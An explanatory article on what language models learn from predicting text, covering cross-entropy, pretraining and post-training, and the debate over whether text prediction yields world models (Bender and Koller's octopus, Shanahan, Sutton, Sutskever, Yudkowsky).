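# Language models as models of text: when patterns in text match the world and when they do not

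## What a language model is trained to predict

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it outputs a probability for each word that might come next. To produce writing, software picks one of those words at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, as are the newer agents that write software or browse the web for a user. These models are called large because they have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set using trillions of words of text.

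Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text, so people often claim that it models text and not the world. How much this claim means depends on what the training score measures and how the text was produced.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list has 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest of the six open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. A common English word usually takes one token, but other languages need more. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

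At each step the model outputs a probability for every token on the list, and the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their example "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software picks "all" and runs the model again, "the" gets 0.77. Multiplying the two steps gives the probability of the continuation "all the", which is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication extends to a whole document of n tokens:

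$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

A program that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens. This requires a special token that marks the end of a text. Without one, there would be a separate distribution for every length, with the probabilities of all two-token strings adding up to one, those of all three-token strings adding up to one, and so on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out the converse, that any probability distribution over whole strings fixes a probability for each continuation of each opening. "Next-word predictor" and "probability distribution over documents" therefore describe the same object, though the first makes the job sound smaller than it is. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of words to predict include the last word of "The square root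 of 4 is" and the name that completes "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is".

A language model is trained to approximate the text distribution, which is the probability of each possible stretch of text in the body of writing it is trained on. Nobody can tabulate this distribution, because most long sentences occur once or never, even on the whole web. But counting works for pairs of words in a small collection. Jurafsky and Martin use 9,332 sentences that people addressed to an early computer system for finding restaurants in Berkeley, California. After "want", the next word was "to" 66% of the time, "chinese" 0.65% and "english" 0.11%. "To" is common because of English grammar, while "chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "english" does because of what people in Berkeley felt like eating. The table of counts has no labels showing which patterns come from grammar and which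 come from people's tastes.

The idea is older than computers. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants. According to Scientific American, 66.3% of the letters after a consonant were vowels, compared with 12.8% of those after a vowel. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated written English as a random source and built increasingly close imitations of it. One imitation, based only on how often one word follows another, contained the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon wanted to transmit messages efficiently, and he set aside their meaning as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM applied the method to speech recognition and named it a "language model". When "back soonish" and "bassoon dish"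 sound too similar to tell apart, a speech recogniser can choose the more likely string. Today's models replace the tables of counts with neural networks, which can give sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has written.

### The training score

Training needs a number that shows how good the predictions are. The number in use starts from surprise, in a technical sense: the surprise at a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 0.44 brings about 1.2 bits of surprise, one with probability 0.08 about 3.6 bits, and one that the model was certain of brings none. Cross-entropy is the average surprise. If p is the text distribution and m is the model's distribution, then

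$$H(p, m) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 m(x)$$

Even a perfect model meets some surprise, since writers do not always continue in the same way. That unavoidable part is the entropy of the text, H(p), which the same formula gives when m equals p. The rest is the relative entropy, and it measures how far the model is from the text distribution:

$$D(p \,\|\, m) = H(p, m) - H(p) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{m(x)}$$

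Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the training text contains many answers to the question of whether a certain museum opens on Mondays, and 70% of them are "yes" and 30% are "no". Suppose also that the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%.

- The cross-entropy is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.4), about 0.91 bits.
- The entropy is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3), about 0.88 bits.
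- The relative entropy is the gap between them, about 0.03 bits.

Further training pushes the model from 60% towards 70%, where the gap disappears.

The three numbers would be the same whether or not the museum actually opens on Mondays. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 95% would score about 1.35 bits, which is worse than 0.91, even if the museum does open on Mondays. A model scores best by matching the split among writers, including their mistakes. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that only outputs "I don't know". It makes no false statements, but it fails completely as a model of the text distribution.

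The 70% is an average over many documents, but a model's prediction depends on everything earlier in the same document. The museum's own website and an old travel forum may have very different splits, and a good model gives different probabilities in the two places. Context can therefore bring the prediction much closer to the truth, although the model is still trained to predict what writers put in each context.

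Nobody knows p, so developers cannot compute the relative entropy. Instead, they estimate the cross-entropy by computing the model's average surprise over a very large sample of text, which is −(1/N) log₂ m(t₁, …, t_N) for N tokens. This is good enough for training because the entropy of the text does not depend on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the relative entropy by the same amount. The estimate assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time. Jurafsky and Martin note that natural language breaks this assumption, so the measured value is an approximation.

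Training resembles a game that Shannon devised, in which a player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and learns the right letter after each miss. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and an algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The algorithm repeats this across the whole body of text.

### What lies behind the text

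Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a language as a probability distribution over sequences of symbols, and a language model as a second distribution that somebody creates to approximate the first. By this definition, a model is good to the extent that the relative entropy between the two distributions is small.

Resnik adds that hidden events give rise to the words on the page, and that a full description of a language covers both. In human writers, the hidden part includes grammar, a rough understanding of how physical objects behave, stereotypes, and misinformation that the writer treats as fact. In Resnik's view, large language models are therefore models of a "true" distribution that involves both observable text and the structure underneath it. Only the text is available for training, so a model could in principle match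 the words through a quite different internal process, though Resnik thinks it would be "shocking" if models this accurate had captured nothing important about the human one.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turn the same thought into a formula with a single hidden variable. Slightly adapted, it reads:

$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_w P(w) \times P(\text{text} \mid w)$$

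Here w is a state of the world, such as the museum being open on Mondays. P(w) is how often the world is in that state when people write. P(text | w) is the probability that a writer produces this text when the world is in state w. It describes the writing process, which includes what people notice, what they believe about it, whether they mention it, and how they word it. The sum runs over all states because writers can produce the same text in many of them. Merrill and colleagues give the example "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." A legendary Viking hero is a more likely source of these lines than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker, but both contribute a term to the sum.

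In the original version, w stands for what the writer believes. That suits the paper's purpose, but it hides factual errors, because a writer who sincerely repeats a falsehood is accurately reporting a belief. If w stands for the world instead, the writer's beliefs become part of P(text | w), and mistakes become visible there. Under either definition, the training data contains only samples from the left side of the equation, without w.

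This has an awkward consequence, which the museum shows. At least three different situations produce "yes" in 70% of the answers:

| Situation | P(open) | P("yes" if open) | P("yes" if closed) | P("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opens on 70% of Mondays and writers report each one correctly | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| It always opens and 30% of writers are mistaken | 1 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 |
| It never opens and 70% of writers copy an outdated guidebook | 0 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |

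A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 fits the left side exactly in every row, although the museum is always open in one row and always closed in another. The text distribution as a whole may still resolve what this one sentence leaves ambiguous. If the museum never opens on Mondays, there should be few accounts of Monday visits and some complaints about locked doors, and a model that has also learned from those sentences has more evidence about whether the museum is open.

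The factors on the right can also be skewed, even where the text is clear. People write about unusual things more readily than usual ones, so how often a statement appears can be a poor guide to how often what it describes occurs. A model that fits the text perfectly reproduces that skew.

### Pretraining, base models and post-training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, with its predictions scored by cross-entropy. This produces a base model, which Kalai and colleagues describe as an approximation to the text distribution. They say an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data.

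That body of text, and so the distribution that a current model approximates, depends partly on developers' choices. Open models rely mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers remove duplicates, boilerplate and adult or toxic pages from such material before training. The filters make mistakes, such as flagging harmless text in African American English as toxic. Authors from the United States and other rich countries are also over-represented. The K2 Team chose its mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and other material based on the test scores it predicted for each mixture at full scale. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text are synthetic, meaning that a program generated them from earlier material.

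A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a question followed directly by its answer may be a rather unlikely string, whereas plays and film scripts often have one named speaker ask a question and another reply. Developers can get answers from a base model by placing a hidden preface before the user's question. The preface describes a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable assistant and includes a few sample exchanges, so that a helpful answer becomes a likely continuation.

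Post-training makes this behaviour more dependable. It usually begins with instruction tuning, where the model learns to predict good responses to sample instructions. This is still token prediction, but on text that developers picked. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two responses, and the training makes responses like the chosen one more probable. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, rewarding the model for correct answers.

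Pretraining uses far more tokens than the later stages of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The largest K2-Horizon model had 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and 330 billion of training on demonstrations, a ratio of about 46 to 1, not counting reinforcement learning. The amount of text used in a stage is a poor measure of how much that stage changed the model's behaviour.

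Resnik gives a more direct reason to expect pretraining to keep influencing a model during later training. The standard method for training on human preferences penalizes a model for moving too far from the text distribution it learned in pretraining. Without this penalty, the output can decay into gibberish that still gets high scores from the automated judge. Resnik's argument mainly concerns training on human preferences, so it does not by itself establish how strongly pretraining constrains a model that spends a long time learning from checked results.

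## The claim that a model of text is not a model of the world

People who say that a language model models text and not the world may mean any of three things:

- The objective claim: training scores the model only on text.
- The content claim: nothing inside the trained system represents the world that the text is about.
- The ability claim: the system can tell you what people would write, but not what will happen.

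The objective claim is true of pretraining by definition. The content and ability claims are more controversial, and neither follows from the objective claim, though people often present them as if they did.

### What the training objective leaves open

A program could learn to predict the next figure in a harbour's old tide tables, scored only against the printed figures. The moon and the sun drive the tides, so a compact program that scores well will probably contain quantities that vary with their positions. Another program with the same objective could score just as well by memorising the tables, without representing the moon or the sun.

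According to *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024), an essay in The New Atlantis, the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained a model in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. He found that the model had learned to tell angry reviews from happy ones, because a reviewer's mood helps to predict the next character. This modest result is compatible with the view of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in the essay, that language models lack "generative world models". But it shows that a model scored only on predicting characters can learn to track something about the person who typed them.

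Scott Alexander's blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, yet a person solving a maths problem is thinking about neither. Similarly, a model that learned by predicting tokens need not work by looking up which token usually follows which. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training objective that a model represents only text. It cannot show that a given model does represent the world, so researchers have looked for such representations inside models trained on Othello moves and planetary orbits.

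The ability claim does not follow from the objective either, because a lot of text reports what happened. A program that could predict the score in tomorrow's match report could predict the result of the match. A system can also have accurate content without the matching ability, or the ability without the content. It might contain an accurate picture of the world and still repeat popular mistakes, because training rewards it for predicting what people usually write. A printed tide table, on the other hand, gives the right time for high water without any understanding of the moon.

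### Form, meaning and the octopus

The best-known argument for the content claim comes from two linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

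$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants the listener to open an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Listeners do this with the help of the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever uses it and also connects words to things that are not words.

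Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings. Such a system's training data contains expressions but no intents. They conclude that the data has too little signal for the system to learn how expressions relate to intents, and that more text would not help because it would also contain only expressions.

Bender and Koller distinguish a speaker's intent from the facts, since speakers can lie or be mistaken. Their conclusion is therefore about what speakers mean, not whether a model's statements are true. They also make a version of the ability claim, that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and illustrate it with a story about an octopus.

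Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They chat over an underwater cable, using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable from the sea floor. O knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but is very good at spotting statistical patterns. After listening long enough, O can predict how B will respond to each of A's messages. O has also noticed which words turn up in similar contexts. But O has never come across a rope or a coconut, and could not pick either one out of a pile of objects by its name.

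One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Most of the messages are small talk to pass the evenings, and O may handle those well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O does not know what the instructions refer to, but they resemble earlier messages about mangos and nails. B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied. In Bender and Koller's view, this is because A assumes the reply comes from a person with something to say, and supplies the meaning herself.

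Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. B has never answered anything like this. A useful reply requires connecting the words to real sticks and a real bear, which O cannot do. At this point A would find out, if she survived, that she was not talking to B.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One answer was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also prompted it with "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that such sums were beyond "any pure LM".

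The prediction about sums failed quickly. Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), published the same month as the paper, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen had already gotten correct sums from GPT-3, the next model in the series, and, with more effort, reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Guerzhoy's *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a short paper on teaching the debate to undergraduates, cites later work in which small models learned to add integers. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller underestimated how much a learner's built-in preferences could help it get from sums on a page to a working model of arithmetic.

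Michael thinks that successes like these don't refute the main argument, because the octopus story was meant to illustrate it, not to serve as a test. Advice about bears is common on the web, and GPT-3 may have been recalling it, whereas B could come up with something new. Bender and Koller's argument requires only that a learner of pure form would fail some test, so no list of passed tests can refute it. But a claim that is compatible with every result so far is little help in judging what a particular model can do.

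GPT-2's failures are weak evidence too, because its test was what Michael calls "out-of-task". O learned to predict B and then had to imitate B, which is a fair test. But GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a page that contains "Three plus five equals" could continue in many ways. Michael's best example involves BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. For "A robin is not a ___", its top guesses were "robin" and "bird". BERT was trained to guess the missing word, not to make the sentence true, so these guesses are weak evidence that it is ignorant about robins.

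### How much grounding the octopus needs

Michael's more serious objection is to the inference that a system cannot learn intents because they are not in the data. Statisticians often estimate quantities that are missing from their data. In a hidden Markov model, for instance, a chain of unseen states produces a sequence of visible symbols. A learner that assumes this structure can sometimes recover the states from the symbols alone, though not their names. It then needs only enough outside information to match its labels to the real ones. Merrill and colleagues formally study a related question in their work on ideal language models.

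To show what this could mean for words, Michael imagines that the octopus, O, has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. O doesn't know what any of these look like. O then swims up to meet A and asks her to point out something light, something dark, something warm and so on. After a handful of examples, O can use "lavender" correctly, though A never pointed at anything lavender. Michael thinks O must have learned the word at least partly while underwater, from the messages.

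Grounding is a connection between words and the things they are about that does not depend only on other words. Bender accepted in discussion that a "toe hold" of grounding, combined with the patterns in language, could in principle take a learner a long way. If so, what text cannot supply may be quite small, though still indispensable for some purposes. For example, before the trip to the surface, O knew a great deal about lavender but could not have picked out a lavender shirt.

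Bender and Koller's own example from programming shows how hard it is to say where text stops and grounding begins. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They say it must fail, because the text of a program does not include what the program does. But programmers also write unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller concede that a system could learn from these if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

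Michael replies that ordinary prediction already covers this. Suppose a function called f doubles its input, and a test begins "assertEquals(f(3), ". The next token is almost certainly 6. A model that reliably makes such predictions for functions it has not seen before is in effect running them, and nobody had to tell it that these lines were special. Michael does see a remaining problem in programmers' habits about what they test. If they mostly test small numbers, a learner will see little evidence of what Java does with very large ones, and may mistake the habits for rules of the language. A person with a computer can check by running the code.

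Guerzhoy compares the octopus to astronomers, who for most of history could watch the sky but not touch anything in it. They still worked out how the planets move, and Kepler did so largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already collected. Guerzhoy suggests that the octopus could likewise settle on the simplest theory of life above the water that accounts for the messages. Without a preference for simple theories, a practically infinite number of theories would fit the messages. Guerzhoy concludes only that there is no clear reason to think the octopus could not learn science this way.

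Astronomers did start with advantages that O lacks, since they could see and had grown up among moving objects. Guerzhoy mentions in passing that Copernicus's first models, with the sun at the centre, predicted the data less well than the best earth-centred models, which relied on epicycles (small circles added to larger ones). Anyone choosing between them by predictive score alone would have picked the wrong arrangement of the planets.

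### What people ask when they ask a model

In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan considers the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the response "Neil Armstrong". He argues that, in an important sense, the user is asking which words are most likely to follow the prompt, given the statistics of a vast body of English text, even though it looks like a question about the Moon.

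He adds two more prompts. "Twinkle, twinkle" leads to "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" leads to "the Shire". To a person, Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, and "little star" is just how the rhyme goes. The core model produces likely words in all three cases. So knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

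Shanahan is right that the model performs the same operation in all three cases, but the differences between the cases show up in text. People write about Armstrong's childhood and flying career the way they write about other real people's, whereas they discuss which chapter Frodo appears in. A model that predicts such passages well has to treat Armstrong and Frodo differently, whatever form this takes inside it.

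Shanahan also writes that the mechanisms inside a model, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts. But its predictions can depend on the facts indirectly, through what people write. If someone else had walked on the Moon first, people would have written a different name, and a model trained on their text would have predicted that name. This dependence fails where writers are wrong or silent, and the model has no separate means of detecting that. Michael makes a related point that what a model stores could be described as facts, but also as common beliefs, claims from encyclopedias or the contents of American school lessons. These overlap a great deal but sometimes disagree, and there is no reason to assume that a model clearly separates them.

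In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) does not object to saying that a bare model encodes knowledge. His concern is the word "belief", which ordinarily applies to creatures that find things out and then change what they do. For example, a person who is unsure whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot cannot, however good its conversation is. Shanahan rejects the frequent reading of his position as the claim that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors.

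### What a person would say and what will happen

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards for their actions, defends the ability claim. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel suggested that a system must build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed. He said that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but that mimicking people is different from having such a model. In his view, language models can predict "what a person would say" but not what will happen.

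Sutton's argument rests on a contrast with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, sees what follows and adjusts if the result was unexpected, so it has a ground truth to learn from. He sees no equivalent for a language model in conversation, because nothing establishes what the right thing to say was and a surprising reply from the user does not change the model. Patel objected that next-token prediction does work this way, since the model guesses and is then corrected. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

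Sutton and Patel seem to be describing different stages. In pretraining, the next token comes from text that a person wrote, and the model's parameters do change when it predicts that token poorly. In ordinary use, the parameters usually stay fixed, as Sutton says, although new text in a conversation can still change what the model outputs next. Patel mentions models that try one approach to a maths problem and switch to another when the first does not work.

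Fixed parameters limit a model, but it can still make predictions. A tide table printed in January is still right in June. If engineers build a breakwater that changes the tides, the table will stay wrong until somebody prints a new one. Sutton's point about surprise is strongest in cases like that, where the world has changed and the system has to detect the change.

What a person would say sometimes matches what will happen. An honest reporter at a football match will write down the score, so predicting the report includes predicting the result. What people write differs from what happens when they guess, repeat each other or leave things out. Researchers test whether a given model can forecast events by asking it about things that have not happened yet. Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, because a system can compute the consequences of its mathematical assumptions but has to learn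 the consequences of actions in the physical world.

### Predicting what produced the text

In a 2023 conversation with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the standard opposing argument. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The statistics of text result from how the world is and how people think, and Sutskever argued that a system has to work out what produced those statistics to compress them. He expected that a good enough predictor could therefore go beyond imitation and extrapolate to what an unusually wise person would do, even if nobody that wise had ever written anything.

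Sutskever had given an example the year before, in Spencer Greenberg's podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next word is the name. He argued that a system that can narrow it down to two or three suspects must have understood something significant about the plot. He added that understanding is a nebulous concept, but anyone can measure how well a system predicts the next word.

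The example is persuasive, but a system could also name the culprit without following the clues. It may have seen reviews that give away the ending, or it may have learned that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect. One correct guess would not show which method it used. Better evidence would come from testing the system on many unpublished novels, including versions in which a changed clue points to somebody else.

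The reward for solving the mystery is also small. Suppose there are eight equally likely suspects and the novel is 100,000 tokens long. The culprit's name has 3 bits of surprise for a system that gives all eight suspects equal probability, and 1 bit for a system that has narrowed the list to two equally likely suspects. The difference of 2 bits, averaged over the whole book, is 0.00002 bits per token. The true reward is larger, because following the plot also helps predict many earlier sentences, such as those in which a character lies about where he was. But training favors whatever lowers the average surprise most easily, and learning a pattern that helps a little on every page can lower it more than an insight that helps only with the culprit's name.

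Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes, such as "3233, 53, 61". The writer picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them, but a system that reads from left to right sees 3233 first and has to factor it to predict the next two numbers. Multiplying large primes is still easy, but factoring their product is so hard that common encryption methods rely on that difficulty.

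Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. A scientist writes a results section after running the experiment, but the predictor has to anticipate the results. A journalist writes down what happened that day, which may be something no human could have foreseen. Predicting a mistake is also harder than making one. A person who makes up nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, but a predictor would have to know that person very well to give the next one a probability of 20%.

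These examples refute the common argument that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. The training score keeps improving past the writers' level of ability. The examples also weaken Sutton's contrast, because what a person would say in a paper's results section depends on what happened in the experiment.

They do not show what training will produce. In the list of primes, the product determines the factors, so a perfect predictor would predict them with certainty. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models will obviously not do this for large primes. A real model is more likely to spread its probability over the possible digits, with a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit, and improve its predictions elsewhere. It can have a very good average score without factoring, though a perfect score would require it.

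In the comments under the post, one reader makes this point by distinguishing the claim that the training task is prediction, which the examples support, from the title's claim that the trained systems are predictors, which the examples hardly address. Moving from the first claim to the second is the same mistake as inferring the content claim from the objective, though Yudkowsky is arguing for the opposite side. Another reader defends him by reading the post more narrowly, as a claim about which improvements the objective rewards. The post is correct on that reading, but it leaves open how far a particular model has progressed.

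Sutskever's argument must be narrowed in a similar way. The training objective rewards a model for representing the causes of text whenever this improves its predictions and no simpler method does as well. This probably happens often, because people write about so many things in so many ways. But it may not happen for any particular fact, and we can't tell from a model's low average surprise which facts it happened for.

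### Learning from other people

Most people who know where Burundi is have never been there and know only because somebody told them. If learning from text meant that a system could not know about the world, the same reasoning would seem to rule out most of what people know.

Patel put a version of this to Sutton, using the example of school and then one from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In the Arctic, hunting a seal and preparing it safely takes many steps that no individual could work out alone. Each generation learns them by copying its elders, perhaps with small improvements. Sutton agreed, but thought this copying was a small addition to a more basic kind of learning. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes to see what happens, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Bender and Koller cite a study in which English-learning infants picked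 up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio.

This evidence is about how humans begin to learn language, and it does not show that every learner has to begin the same way. It is compatible with Michael's suggestion that a little contact with the world makes a great deal of text usable. An adult who already speaks a language can learn a new word from a book without ever seeing the thing it names.

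The better reply is that people can check what they are told. Shanahan notes that they can, for example, go and look, consult a book, ask someone who knows, or argue it out with others. Few people will ever check where Burundi is, but Shanahan requires only that whoever holds beliefs can in general revise them in light of evidence from the world. A model with fixed parameters and no connection to anything but the user's messages is badly placed to make such revisions.

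Acting on the world also helps to separate causes from coincidences. A reader can learn the results of other people's experiments from text, as Kepler learned from Brahe's recorded observations, and so is not limited to noticing which things occur together. But a reader cannot choose the next experiment. If the text leaves it unclear whether the museum in the earlier example opens on Mondays, rereading will not help, but a person can go there on a Monday and try the door.

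This reply has less force against a system that can check some things itself. Shanahan describes extending the bare model with images, then with tools that fetch web pages or run code, and then with a robot body that has a camera. He thinks each addition makes it more natural to speak of belief without qualification. A system that can run a Java program no longer has to infer what the program does from other people's unit tests.

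## How text carries facts about the world, and what it leaves open

Text can inform a reader about the world because, as with the first person to walk on the Moon, what people write depends on what happened. How much a text reveals depends on how differently people would write if the facts were different. Suppose a reader is unsure whether the world is in state w₁ or state w₂. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading:

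$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid \text{text})}{P(w_2 \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid w_1)}{P(\text{text} \mid w_2)}$$

Statisticians call the last factor the likelihood ratio. If people would write the text ten times as often in w₁ as in the other state, reading it multiplies the odds of w₁ by ten. If they would write it equally often in both states, the odds stay the same. For the museum in the earlier example, a diary entry about a Monday visit strongly favours Monday opening, while a review of the museum's café has a ratio close to one. To get the ratio right, a reader has to know something about how the text was written, because a hundred travel sites that copied one guidebook provide about as much evidence as the guidebook alone.

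In a 2019 essay, the blogger Philosophy Bear concluded from this dependence that a program that models language also models the world that language models, because modelling is transitive. The essay's example is GPT-2 trained on chess games in standard notation. The rules of chess appear in these records as a kind of grammar, which a program can learn without being shown a board.

Philosophy Bear grants in a footnote that only true sentences mirror the world, but says that most of what people say is at least roughly true. A bigger problem is that transitivity can fail for imperfect models, so an imperfect model of text may not capture the world that the text describes. A photocopy of a map may reproduce the lettering sharply but lose the faint coastline. Similarly, a language model with a good average score may have missed a particular fact.

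### Words that occur together

In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth gave the classic statement of the distributional hypothesis, that the contexts in which an expression occurs carry information about its meaning. "Doctor" and "nurse", for instance, both occur near "hospital" and "patient". According to *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Harris also applied the idea to whole sentences, arguing that linguists could build a theory of meaning from data on which sentences occur together.

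For example, suppose news articles mention four cities, P, Q, R and S, and nearby cities appear together more often than distant ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the number of articles naming any two of the cities is exactly 120,000 divided by the distance between them in kilometres.

| Pair | Articles naming both | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 400 | 300 km |
| R and S | 400 | 300 km |
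| Q and R | 300 | 400 km |
| P and S | 300 | 400 km |
| P and R | 240 | 500 km |
| Q and S | 240 | 500 km |

On a flat map, P, Q, R and S can be these six distances apart only if they are the corners of a rectangle, in that order. A program can therefore draw the map from counts of names, without any coordinates.

The program cannot determine from the counts which way is north or whether the corners run clockwise, because rotating the rectangle or flipping it over changes none of the distances. Without the figure of 120,000, it could work out the rectangle's proportions but not its size. The true positions of any three of the cities would settle all of this and also locate the fourth.

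Real counts are much messier, because large cities get more mentions and people name London and New York together for reasons other than distance. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) credits Louwerse and Zwaan, among others, with showing that language encodes geography and that simple statistics can approximately recover relative positions. These studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities, and the correlations were fairly weak. Louwerse and Benesh also found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, so the method recovers the geography that writers have in mind, even when the place does not exist.

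### Reading entailment from probabilities

Relations between the meanings of sentences are harder to recover than distances. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Suppose John has between zero and three cats. Then "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat", because the first is true if he has two or three cats, and the second is true if he has one, two or three.

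In their 2022 paper on ideal language models, Merrill and colleagues prove that entailment leaves a trace in text probabilities, provided that speakers follow a simplified version of the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Such speakers try to be informative and brief. After saying x, a speaker who believes the world is in state w says y with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha \, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big)$$

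Here I(y | x; w) is the information that y gives a listener who has already heard x, c(y) is the cost of saying y, such as its length, and α sets how much the speaker cares about information. The important assumption is that y gives the listener no information if it already follows from x. The proof treats the end of a text, written $, as a sentence that is always true and so never informative.

The theorem states that x entails y exactly when

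$$\log \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} - \log \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)} = 0$$

- p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.
- p(x$) is the probability that a text consists of x and then stops.
- p(yy) is the probability that a text begins with y said twice.
- p(y$) is the probability that a text consists of y and then stops.

The first ratio compares saying y after x with stopping after x. If y adds nothing to x, this ratio depends only on the effort of saying y and the effort of stopping. The second ratio involves repeating y, which never adds anything, so it always depends only on those two things. Subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels the effort terms and leaves a measure of what y adds after x.

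The 2024 paper has a convenient set of sentences for trying this out. Let x be "I have two cats", and suppose that the probabilities have the following made-up ratios:

| Second sentence, y | p(xy) / p(x$) | p(yy) / p(y$) | Difference of natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat. | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| One is orange. | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| I don't have a cat. | 0.0002 | 0.02 | −4.6 |

"I have a cat" scores zero because it is as redundant after x as it would be after itself. "One is orange" scores above zero because it adds new information, and the contradiction scores below zero.

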